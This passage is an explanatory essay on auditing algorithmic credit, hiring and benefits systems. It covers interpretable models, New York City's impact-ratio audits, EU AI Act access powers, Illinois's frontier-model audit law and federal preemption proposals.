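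Readable models still need testing. The loan system has a one-line formula, but its designers could overlook that 28 years at one address makes up for an income of €5,000. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see how a simple model priced flats were worse at noticing its large mistakes than people who could not, apparently because they had too much information. Scenario tests are easier to interpret when the tester can look up why a case failed.

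Rudin's argument is strong for lenders and benefit offices that mostly use tabular data, and following it would make much of the dispute over access unnecessary. It doesn't help an auditor who must examine an opaque system already in use.

### What auditors may demand by law

New York City's Local Law 144 asks for less than Cen and Alur's minimum. An independent auditor has to calculate the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that a hiring tool selects, and compare it with the share for the most selected group:

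$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

If a tool shortlists 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The auditor can calculate this from a spreadsheet of past results without submitting a case. But the ratio can't separate bias from differences in qualifications, and a tool that penalises women could have a ratio of 1 if the women who applied were better qualified. Matched pairs would help here, but the law does not require them. The auditor may use invented applicants to calculate the required figures only if there is too little past data, though she may run extra tests.

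Employers need not act on the result, according to city guidance cited in National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. But ignoring a bad result has become riskier because a state law signed in December 2025 expressly allows discrimination claims based on a practice's effects. That month, the state comptroller found significant gaps in enforcement, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). In October 2026, the head of the responsible city agency emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The audit requirements appear unchanged since then.

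European regulators have much broader powers on paper. Under Article 74 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, national authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and its training and test data. They can get the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and the other material has proved insufficient. This resembles Cen and Alur's principle of granting more access as needed, except that it starts with documents and data. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request documents and, if those are insufficient, ask for tests of the system.

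These powers belong to public authorities, and the Act generally lets makers of credit, hiring and benefits systems assess their own compliance. The postponed duties for such systems don't start until December 2027, so there is little compliance to check yet. But if an organisation processes personal data, data protection authorities can already demand information from it and inspect its equipment.

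The most demanding American audit rule covers different companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that the auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Those materials could include access to a model, but the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and its own safety framework, and documents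 may often be enough for that. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported an objection from TechNet, an industry group, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

A lender would not fall under that law unless it also built enormous models. Colorado's 2024 AI law did cover credit decisions, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. An auditor checking for that should probably ask for the list of inputs before running any tests.

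Congress may still change the legal position in Illinois. A pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning third-party audits. The bill exempts rules about organisations that use AI, so a state could still require a lender or an employer to let auditors test its system. Broadband Breakfast reported that on 19 November 2026 one of the bill's sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand.
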